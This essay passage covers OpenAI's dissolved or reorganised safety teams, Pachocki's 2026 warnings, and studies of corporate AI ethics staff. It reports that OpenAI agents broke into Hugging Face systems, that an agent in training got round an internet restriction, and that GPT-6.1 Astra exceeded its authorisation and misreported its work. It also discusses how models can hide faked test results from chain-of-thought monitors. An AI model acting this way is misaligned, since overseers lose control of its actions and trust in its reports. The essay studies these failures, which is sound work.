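In 2023, LeCun told senators it was too early to worry about controlling superhuman machines. In July of that year, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder, started the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment, to work on that problem. Ten months later, both men had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Under its next chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI broke up two more groups and divided the work of a third. Pachocki also takes catastrophic risk seriously, and in 2026 he publicly called for AI companies to slow down.

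### What Superalignment was for

Sutskever and Leike set out the team's aims in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and they wanted to solve the main technical problems of controlling it within four years.

Developers usually make a chatbot behave well by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone can judge a summary of a news story, but may not be able to judge a proof that no mathematician can follow.

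Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it at scale with large amounts of computing power. They would use AI to help people evaluate other AI, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. They would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that their methods caught them. But if the first automated researcher was subtly untrustworthy, running it at scale would multiply its mistakes, so the team had to align that system by other means first.

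The team published one well-known experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023. A small model stood in for human supervisors, and a much stronger one, GPT-4, learned from the small model's often mistaken labels. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

recovered share = (score after weak supervision − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

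If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks, but much less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The result was encouraging, but a small model makes different mistakes from a person, and recovering half the gap does not amount to controlling the strong model.

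Superalignment was a safety team in the strict sense. OpenAI said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts on misuse, disinformation, bias and the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

### The promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to superintelligence alignment over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI secured more compute. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by then, it promised 200, which would be only 2% of the total if it later secured 10,000.

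Even so, six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to the promised computing power. The team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budgets. When it asked for extra processors between budgets, as any OpenAI researcher could, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

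OpenAI could argue that it had not broken its promise, because the terms were vague. One person told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team. It had also promised the computing power to the problem, not only to this team, so it could have counted related work elsewhere. But OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, and a company that planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth year would have had little reason to break up the team in the first year.

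The shortage stopped the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. It also shows that being chief scientist gave Sutskever little influence over the budget. He had made alignment his main research focus, but other executives controlled the processors.

### Sutskever and the board crisis

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and three other members of OpenAI's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Sutskever told him of the decision. The board said that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Sutskever and several other directors then left the board.

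There is little evidence that the board removed Altman over a safety dispute, although Sutskever, the director who told him the news, also ran the team that worried about extinction. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In testimony for a lawsuit in 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had written for the independent directors, which accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. A director could reasonably think such conduct dangerous at a company building powerful AI, but the complaint is more about trust than about any model or test.

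Whatever its cause, the crisis hurt Superalignment. Sutskever kept his title until May 2024 but never returned to work. Some reports said he was leading the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he played no part in it after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for computing power. Five of them thought the team's access to it became worse after the crisis.

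Another person disagreed and told Kahn that the team had lacked computing power from the start. If so, even an influential chief scientist on good terms with the chief executive could not get his team the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised. The two accounts are mostly compatible, since a shortage can start early and get worse.

### The dissolution and Leike's criticism

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024 and named Pachocki as his successor. Leike resigned the same week. The company then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups.

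Leike wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep raising the standard of its safety work as models became more powerful. They wanted rigorous testing, a "very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn understood this as a shift towards testing models in development and away from theoretical work on making future models safe.

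That is a defensible research strategy, because alignment researchers learn a lot from real models, and Superalignment had relied on experiments too. But Altman and Brockman's answer, as Kahn quotes it, did not address the missing computing power, which a team needs to do such testing.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. The company had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this provision and that he had not known about it. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and would have it changed. The agreements would nevertheless have discouraged former staff from publicly supporting or correcting Leike's account.

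OpenAI put John Schulman, another co-founder, in charge of alignment research. He left in August 2024 for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined.

### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world could handle increasingly capable AI. Miles Brundage, who led it as senior adviser, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was dispersing his staff. The economists, who had recently become a separate group, would work under the new chief economist. The others would join various teams, and some projects would pass to a new group, Mission Alignment.

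Brundage said he left because he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely, and thought he would have more effect from outside. He added that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for AGI, though he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial. He gave no separate reason for closing the team. The team may have depended on him, which was also a weakness, because OpenAI could have appointed another leader if it wanted to keep the work in one place.

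### Mission Alignment

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to help employees and the public understand the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Despite its name, the team did not do technical alignment research. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher, led the team.

In February 2026 Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the group and moved its six or seven members to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company and said the staff would continue to do similar work. Achiam became chief futurist and was assigned to study how AI might change the world.

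The closure did little harm to safety testing because the group had not tested models. It mattered more for the projects the group had inherited from AGI Readiness, which had now lost the team running them for the second time in 16 months. Achiam and the company's ethics chief, Chloe Bakalar, had both left OpenAI by August, according to a Financial Times report cited in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The same article lists several commercial executives who had left or changed jobs, including a chief revenue officer and a chief operating officer, so OpenAI was not losing only senior people who worried about risk.

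### Safety teams under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new post of vice-president of research and safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the change in a memo. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Heidecke's responsibilities had included alignment and tests for dangerous abilities. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

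News of the memo came out on 10 July, just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the change cannot have been a response to it. The change gave safety staff a manager with influence over how researchers train models, and it also gave Glaese a conflict of interest like Wang's at Meta.

The memo came from Chen, and there is no sign that Pachocki ordered the merger. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, Evans quotes Fidji Simo, then the company's head of product: "Jakub and Mark set the research direction for the long run". That makes Pachocki much more powerful than LeCun was in his last months at Meta, but it does not establish that he manages Jain or decides her budget.

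### The Preparedness dispute

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, the newspaper linked the change to OpenAI's preparations to go public and said senior staff in separate teams had taken over the team's duties.

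"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

The Next Web had published its story without asking OpenAI for comment, and admitted that it should have asked. Its 18 August update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The update also pointed out that both sides describe the same division of work, with senior people in charge of separate risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a Preparedness team. No jobs appear to have been lost.

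The label would matter less if outsiders knew how the specialists work together. If a model is fairly good at both breaking into computers and biology, the cybersecurity and biology leaders might each judge it tolerable, although someone could use it to break into a laboratory's systems and then use what it found there. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, the person who has to put the two findings together is presumably Jain, who also manages the rest of the safety work. A dedicated team could have worked on this full-time.

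OpenAI has continued the assessments. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, contains a Preparedness assessment with tests for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and self-improvement risks, the same areas the spokesperson listed in August. This rules out the worst interpretation, that OpenAI stopped checking for catastrophic risks while it prepared to sell shares. It does not settle who was right about the disbandment, because one team or three separate groups could equally have produced the assessment.

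### Pachocki's warning

On 6 September, three weeks after the dispute, Pachocki (2026) called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*. He expected the next few years to bring advances at least as large as those since 2023, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer".

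He was unusually frank about the weaknesses of OpenAI's own methods. One common approach rewards a model during training when its actions fit a set of written principles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned some limits this way and avoided deceiving people to get in, but they still broke into systems they should not have accessed. Another approach shows the model many examples of good behaviour early in training. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model learns to adapt its good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

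OpenAI's main check on such failures is to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If a model writes that it will fake a test result and trainers punish that sentence, the model may learn to leave the sentence out and fake the result anyway. So OpenAI tried to judge only the results in training. When it released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the reasoning from users. Pachocki wrote that the main purpose was to avoid later pressure to tidy the reasoning up. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from copying it.

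That protection is weakening. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which trainers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Shah and Dragan at DeepMind criticised GPT-6 Astra for the same loss of readability, so OpenAI's chief scientist and its competitors' safety researchers largely agree on this point.

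Pachocki nevertheless defended continuing. He argued that companies need strong models to repair software before other people's AI can attack it, and that OpenAI has to pursue self-improving AI to stay at the frontier and influence what happens there. The first argument is persuasive for a model that finds security flaws, but harder to apply to models whose reasoning their makers can no longer check. The second could justify almost any speed if every laboratory believed it. Pachocki seems to see this, because he called racing forward at all costs "absurd" and asked for widely required safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

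The essay's timing did not help Pachocki's credibility. GPT-6 Astra had come out three days earlier, and on the day of the essay OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, drew the same contrast. A sceptic could read the essay as an advertisement for the power of the company's models, but Pachocki also disclosed faults in OpenAI's most important monitoring method, which an advertisement would be unlikely to mention.

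### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in 2026 after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. It stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. On 20 September, an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run, then paused other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools.

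A few days later, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had done worse in safety tests and that OpenAI withdrew it on the eve of its annual developer conference.

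This is strong evidence that test results could still stop a release at OpenAI, even after the safety teams had lost much of their independence. It is weaker evidence of the safety staff's influence, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would have noticed. A better test of that influence would be a model that customers liked and that worried only the specialists.

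Nobody has said publicly who made these decisions, and the reports attribute them to OpenAI. Under the 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group made recommendations and the chief executive or his delegate made the final decision, overseen by a safety committee of the board. If that procedure still applied, Altman or his delegate made these decisions. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which suggests that he supported such pauses and perhaps expected more of them. He may have been the person who argued for them, or he may equally have been explaining a policy that Altman had already settled after an embarrassing attack on another company.

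### October and November

OpenAI resumed the paused training by mid-November, after cutting off its models' access to the internet. That measure directly addresses the fault that caused the pause, but it offers less protection against a model that misbehaves once it is on sale and connected to customers' email and files.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after scrapping GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that the new model behaved about as well in alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public release to reach its "High" level for AI self-improvement, one of the dangers Pachocki had written about in September.

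On 22 November Pachocki made his proposal more specific. He suggested that laboratories agree on limits to the ability of new models, and cross each limit only after reaching a defined milestone in understanding and monitoring them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word or fragment that actually comes next at position *i*, then over *N* positions

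log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *pᵢ*

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores for how well OpenAI's models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the models that began regularly solving long-standing mathematical problems about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the models gave the correct next fragment of code a typical probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%. Pachocki expected further new abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or roughly 50%, but could not say what they would be.

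Perplexity is appealing because developers can measure it before anyone turns the model into a product. However, small changes in the score go with very large changes in what models can do, so a limit set slightly too loose would permit much more capable models. Laboratories also split text into fragments differently and train on different data, and nobody outside OpenAI has its code to test on. A company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable through later training. Pachocki accepted that perplexity would have to be one measure among several. He did not propose an initial limit or a date.

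Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Exame noted that it announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force.

### What the scientists obtained for the teams

Sutskever obtained a team, a co-leader, a public promise and prominence for a subject that many researchers still considered science fiction, but he did not obtain the processors. After he lost his fight with Altman, his support may even have hurt the team, because its best advocate was now the director who had delivered the news of Altman's dismissal. A team that depends on one powerful supporter gains or loses influence with that person, even in disputes that have nothing to do with its work.

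Pachocki has lasted longer and kept Altman's public support. His clearest achievement is in research, where OpenAI tried for years to leave its models' reasoning unsupervised during training so that researchers could read it. A safety team without allies in research probably could not have imposed this rule on the people who trained the models. He has also given outsiders better information about the weaknesses of OpenAI's methods than most companies give about their own.

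Pachocki did not keep the teams together. Every reorganisation after Superalignment took place while he was chief scientist, and he does not seem to have commented publicly on any of them. He may not have minded. In September he wrote that alignment advances together with AI in general, which is a principled reason to want safety staff inside the research division. He may have seen the July merger as an improvement, though Leike might have disagreed.

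His proposals are mostly aimed at other laboratories and governments. He has asked for shared limits and outside auditors, but he is not reported to have asked in either essay for a guaranteed budget for Jain's staff or a right for them to stop a release. If a shared limit came into force, those staff would have an outside rule to cite against their own managers. In November 2026 they still depended on OpenAI's executives to take their results seriously, as they had done with GPT-6.1.

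## What studies of ethics and safety staff found across companies

The disputes at Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI became public because they ended in a closure, a dismissal or a resignation. Three research teams have interviewed ethics staff at a wider range of companies about their everyday work, promising them anonymity. The interviewees said they had little formal power, faced constant pressure to launch products and depended heavily on a few sympathetic managers. Their accounts suggest that the famous cases are fairly typical in those respects. They said very little about chief scientists.

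### Who the researchers interviewed

| Study | Date of interviews | Sample | People left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 people at 19 organisations on four continents, 21 of them in the United States | Those who only did research |
| Ali and colleagues | Published in 2023 | 25 people, including four who worked in machine learning but not on ethics | No stated exclusions |
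| Ahlawat and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 26 people at eight companies, all in the United States | Those who only did research, and legal and policy staff |

All three research teams asked open-ended questions and then grouped the answers by theme. They found many of their interviewees through personal contacts or recommendations from people they had already interviewed. Frustrated employees may have recommended other frustrated employees, which would make the findings too negative. But the most frightened employees may have refused to talk, which would have the opposite effect. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

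Anonymity helped people speak freely, but nobody can compare an interviewee's account with the product manager's. Readers also can't tell how many interviewees came from the four companies in the famous cases. If many did, the studies partly repeat those cases and are a weaker test of whether those cases are typical. Some of the researchers also worked in industry. Rakova's co-authors included people at the consultancy Accenture and the music company Spotify, and one of Ali's worked at Google.

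### Policy and practice

Sociologists use the term decoupling for the gap between the policies an organisation announces and what it does in practice. Ali and colleagues give the example of a head teacher who introduces a new teaching policy but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it. An organisation can also follow a policy but fail to achieve its purpose. For example, every product team might fill in an ethics form without changing a product.

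In 2019 many companies had no formal responsible-AI team. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 14 worked only on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered for it on top of their official jobs. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

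Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some interviewees learned to use this pressure by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica [an American investigative news organisation] found out about ...?" Others argued that fixing a fault before launch was much cheaper than repairing the damage afterwards.

Rakova and colleagues also asked what made the work easier. Interviewees mentioned official roles that they could adapt as the work changed, internal review boards, a way to take problems to senior management, and shared responsibility among all the teams building a product. The main hindrances were uncertainty about whose job the work was and targets based on revenue or clicks. Formal structure didn't always help, because some companies had rigid systems of targets that didn't reward staff for resolving ethical problems, which made it hard for them to justify the time.

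When the team presented its early results at a machine-learning conference, 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several recommended letting people at many levels veto a system, and said no other consideration should override the veto. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI, and their recommendations are not evidence that a veto works.

Ali and colleagues found signs that ethics staff are more isolated than they realise. The researchers contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of those had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but their answers contrast with the accounts of the ethics staff, most of whom had described product teams as agreeable and willing to help. The director who bristled at the idea of consulting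 his company's fairness team said that ethical problems "rarely surface" there, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

### Attaching ethics checks to existing procedures

Ahlawat and colleagues describe how some companies had made ethics reviews part of the normal release process by 2023. Ethics staff usually began with a voluntary review and spent their time "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to take part. Once the teams were used to it, senior managers made the review compulsory, like the existing privacy and security reviews. Some ethics teams also agreed joint targets with product teams, so both had a reason to finish the work.

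Even a compulsory review usually left the final decision to the product team, so ethics staff still had to persuade it. They relied mainly on three arguments:

- **The law.** This was the most effective. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called something a legal requirement, it would override any amount of "executive disgruntlement and disagreement".
- **Product quality.** Customers don't want a chatbot that insults them or makes things up, so a safer product may also sell better.
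- **A crisis.** During an election or a public scandal, companies gave ethics staff more freedom to act. One engineer found a way to tell apart kinds of sensitive content during such a period, and this led to a broader project on sensitive content.

These arguments work because they appeal to the company's interests, so they fail when those interests differ from the public's. One manager said that if a fairness problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would clearly harm the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. An engineer who wanted to promote local community content met resistance because such content was too small a part of the product to affect the team's main targets. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that a company can launch.

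The legal argument can also change what a team does. Some interviewees said compliance had taken over much of their work and left less time for explaining AI decisions to users. Meta's Responsible AI team went through a similar shift after 2022.

Not everyone interviewed wanted more power. Many saw their job as supplying good information and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. One scientist was frustrated by the compromises product teams made but said that leaving the decision to them was "the right way for it to be done". That is reasonable if the manager hears the warning and considers it fairly, but the manager's incentives make this difficult.

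### How a warning loses its force

Suppose that three weeks before a new chatbot launches, an ethics specialist tests it and finds that it gives harmful advice on a sensitive subject. A proper fix would take six weeks. The interviews describe most of what could happen next in a case like this.

Ethics staff may struggle even to test a product. One scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that a product team did not give ethics staff access to a version that behaved like the real product, so the staff had to write their own programs to collect its answers.

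An ethics specialist without a veto has to take her results to the product manager, whose targets depend on launching on time. The manager knows what a delay would cost, but the harm the specialist is warning about has not happened yet and may never happen. One interviewee explained that such a warning could not compete with a promise to "contribute 20% to our main goal metric by the end of Q3". A former intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and that he never saw evidence that strong while he worked there.

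The manager could refuse, but a compromise is also likely. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team thought allowing them was an exciting feature and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere. The manager might also choose a quick fix, as when one company blocked a list of terms before a public demonstration and broke some of its other systems.

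If a manager promises a proper fix in a later version, an ethics specialist will have to argue for it again when the next deadline approaches. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams were likely to keep postponing ethics work unless it was one of their official goals.

An ethics or safety specialist in a dispute with a product manager needs help from someone senior to that manager. Several interviewees had executives who supported them in such disputes and gave their teams money and staff, but others had no such support. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it was "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

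If her supporter leaves the company, the specialist loses no formal power over the product, because she never had any. But the product manager no longer expects a call from someone senior and has less reason to listen to her. This last point is an inference, since none of the three studies follows a team through the loss of its main supporter. It fits most accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment team after Ilya Sutskever fell out with Sam Altman.

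Reorganisations can have a similar effect. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what his team had already tried. An ethics specialist who spends a year winning a product team's trust may have to start again when the company moves its staff.

A mandatory review helps with the early steps because the product team has to go to the specialist and provide documents, but it helps less at the end unless someone outside the product team can block the launch.

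### The personal cost of objecting

Because so much depends on persuasion, the person who objects takes most of the risk. Ali and colleagues found that companies judged employees by their contribution to growth or revenue, so someone who delayed a launch could damage their own career. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to become a whistle-blower if a serious fault appeared close to launch, and he saw no protection for whistle-blowers.

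Interviewees thought the risk was greater for women and members of minorities. One woman of colour said that people who had experienced discrimination were often the most committed to the work, and so felt obliged to speak up. She also had to stay polite when colleagues attacked her in ways that reminded her of racist internet forums. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example of what could happen.

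These accounts are good evidence that ethics staff feel exposed, but they don't show how often companies punish them. Measuring that would require comparing the promotions and dismissals of ethics staff with those of similar employees in other jobs. Rakova and colleagues noticed signs of stress in some interviewees' voices. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, but the study does not report why.

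### Newer studies

More recent research confirms much of this but also shows that companies have become better organised. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Only two of the 161 included a controlled experiment.

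The biggest improvement was in routine work. In early studies, many participants had never tested a system for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a scandal. In studies since 2023, many have described established procedures at their companies. Some staff now have targets for documenting how models perform. The 26 people Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. The volunteers whom Rakova and colleagues met in 2019 are therefore a poor guide to how large companies organise the work today.

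The balance of power has changed less. More than 120 of the 161 papers mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Staff still complained that they had time only for superficial tests. Start-ups struggled even more than large technology companies, many of which at least had dedicated teams. Meta, Google and Microsoft may therefore have treated their ethics staff better than many smaller companies did.

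Across more than 120 papers, Deng and colleagues also found that people doing responsible-AI work often lacked the training to do it well. Complaints about their lack of power can obscure this problem, which a veto would not fix. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which was suitable, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Generative AI has made the work harder, because a chatbot can produce a huge range of answers and it is often unclear whom they might harm.

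Several papers may describe the same company, and researchers who study obstacles are likely to find some, so the count of 120 papers does not show that three-quarters of companies neglect responsible AI. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft, so its account of progress should be read with some caution. However, its finding that companies give this work low priority is unflattering to their employer.

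*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), one of the few studies based on observation, supports the interviews. The researchers sat in on three governance meetings and eight project meetings at one technology organisation in 2023, and on four working sessions between a governance employee and a data scientist. They had intended to improve the organisation's templates and checklists, but found a bigger problem: many of the staff who were supposed to use these felt the process had little to do with them or resisted it. Because the researchers watched both sides, they did not have to rely on ethics staff to describe their colleagues. They warn against assuming that other organisations are the same.

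None of these studies focuses on the safety teams that test frontier models. Deng and colleagues included safety and red-teaming in their search terms, but their sources most often covered fairness testing, explaining how models work, and documentation. The older interviews can't show how frontier safety staff compare with the people interviewed. Frontier safety staff may have more influence, since companies such as Meta and Google have written policies that make some releases depend on safety tests. They may also face more pressure, because their findings can delay a company's most important model.

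### Published research and safety grades

Interviews show how staff see their work, but a count of published papers might be a more objective measure of how much a company invests in it. The review by Deng and colleagues provides only a small part of such a count. About 20% of its 161 papers had an author from industry, while 87% had one from a university. These figures show who studies responsible AI inside companies, but they don't measure how much ethics or safety research the companies publish.

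A full count of papers would also be hard to interpret. A company that moves researchers into product teams may publish less while doing just as much to prevent harm. Another company could publish many papers after its lawyers had removed the most awkward findings, the kind of editing one Google researcher complained about.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* takes a different approach and grades companies on their safety practices. The institute is an advocacy group that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. It asked experts to assess nine companies in the index published in July 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that they used public data and information from the companies to judge six areas:

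- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

The 2026 AI Safety Index graded nine companies, not including Microsoft, and gave none of them more than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, both graded C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

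The low grades partly reflect the standard the institute chose. In the previous edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D for existential safety, and Meta got an F, according to The Independent. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely might give that category less weight. The ranking is probably more useful than the letter grades, because the reviewers applied the same categories to every company.

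Even the ranking shows little about how much influence safety staff have. Meta rose after publishing a more detailed framework in April 2026, which may have helped its grade. But a company can publish a better policy while its product managers keep ignoring the people who carry it out, and this decoupling might not lower its grade. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. That same month, OpenAI placed its safety teams under an executive who also managed research.

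### What the research says about chief scientists

These studies are mostly about product managers and the executives above them. When interviewees talked about "leadership", they usually meant people who controlled budgets, staff or launch dates. None of the three interview studies examined chief scientists as a separate group or tested whether a scientist's public opinions affected an ethics team.

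The closest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who report that even senior people with responsible-AI duties often gave new positions to product and model development. A research leader who controls hiring could do the same without having a strong opinion about AI risk.

The closures at Meta and Microsoft look fairly typical given these findings, because the teams had little formal power and their companies wanted to launch AI products quickly. Jeff Dean's dispute with Gebru is harder to compare because it began with a research paper, and both Rakova and colleagues and Ahlawat and colleagues left out people who only did research. Those researchers deal with research leaders most often and are the most likely to have a paper blocked. If chief scientists regularly used their authority to block papers, these two studies could easily have missed it.

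## Arrangements meant to keep such teams independent

In a hypothetical case, a safety team finds two weeks before a model's planned release that a simple trick gets around the model's safeguards and makes it give useful help with a dangerous virus. The team asks for a six-week delay. Whether the company agrees depends partly on whom the team reports to.

If the responsible-AI team reports to the chief scientist, its leader takes the result to the person whose staff built the model. The chief scientist can order the delay that day, or can decide that the finding isn't serious enough and overrule the team without anyone else's approval. The chief executive may then hear only that the model passed its tests with some conditions, and the board may hear nothing. The team's leader could appeal to the chief executive, but she would be bypassing the manager who sets her pay.

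If the team reports to the policy division, as one DeepMind team has since Google moved it in 2026, its leader takes the result to an executive who has no launch to protect and no power over the model. That executive can drop the objection or pass it to the chief scientist, who can reject it, so two people can now overrule the team. But if the two executives disagree, their common manager must decide, and the chief executive and colleagues who speak to legislators will probably learn of the dispute.

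If the team reports to a committee of the board, neither executive can keep the team's objection from the directors. The committee can still reject the team's advice, and the full board can normally overrule the committee, but the directors will all know about the disagreement and the minutes will probably record it. However, if the committee meets four times a year and nothing obliges the company to wait, the public may be using the model before the directors read the team's finding.

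A board committee therefore needs a second rule, requiring the company to delay a release while an objection is open. That rule would also help a team that reports to the chief scientist, because somebody would have to answer the objection before launch.

### Three lines of defence

Many banks and other large companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". The first line is the staff who run the business and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is specialists, such as a compliance department, who set standards, give advice and monitor the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working and reports to the board.

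*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) suggested how AI companies could use the scheme. Researchers and product developers would form the first line, risk and compliance specialists the second, and internal auditors the third. Schuett argued that this could expose risks that nobody is responsible for, make precautions more effective and help directors oversee executives. In the invented example, the model's developers would have to fix the fault, and the safety team would set the standard and object if they fell short of it. Auditors would later check whether such objections reached the right people.

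Meta's Responsible AI team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI both did second-line work. Embedding such staff in product teams moves them towards the first line and may leave nobody to challenge those teams. The third line has been less visible in AI companies, though Meta's governance group does something similar.

Schuett's paper is a proposal and includes no results from an AI company that had tried the scheme. The record in finance is also mixed. Traders can ignore a bank's risk department, and many large banks that had all three lines still took disastrous risks before the 2008 crisis.

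### Evidence from banks

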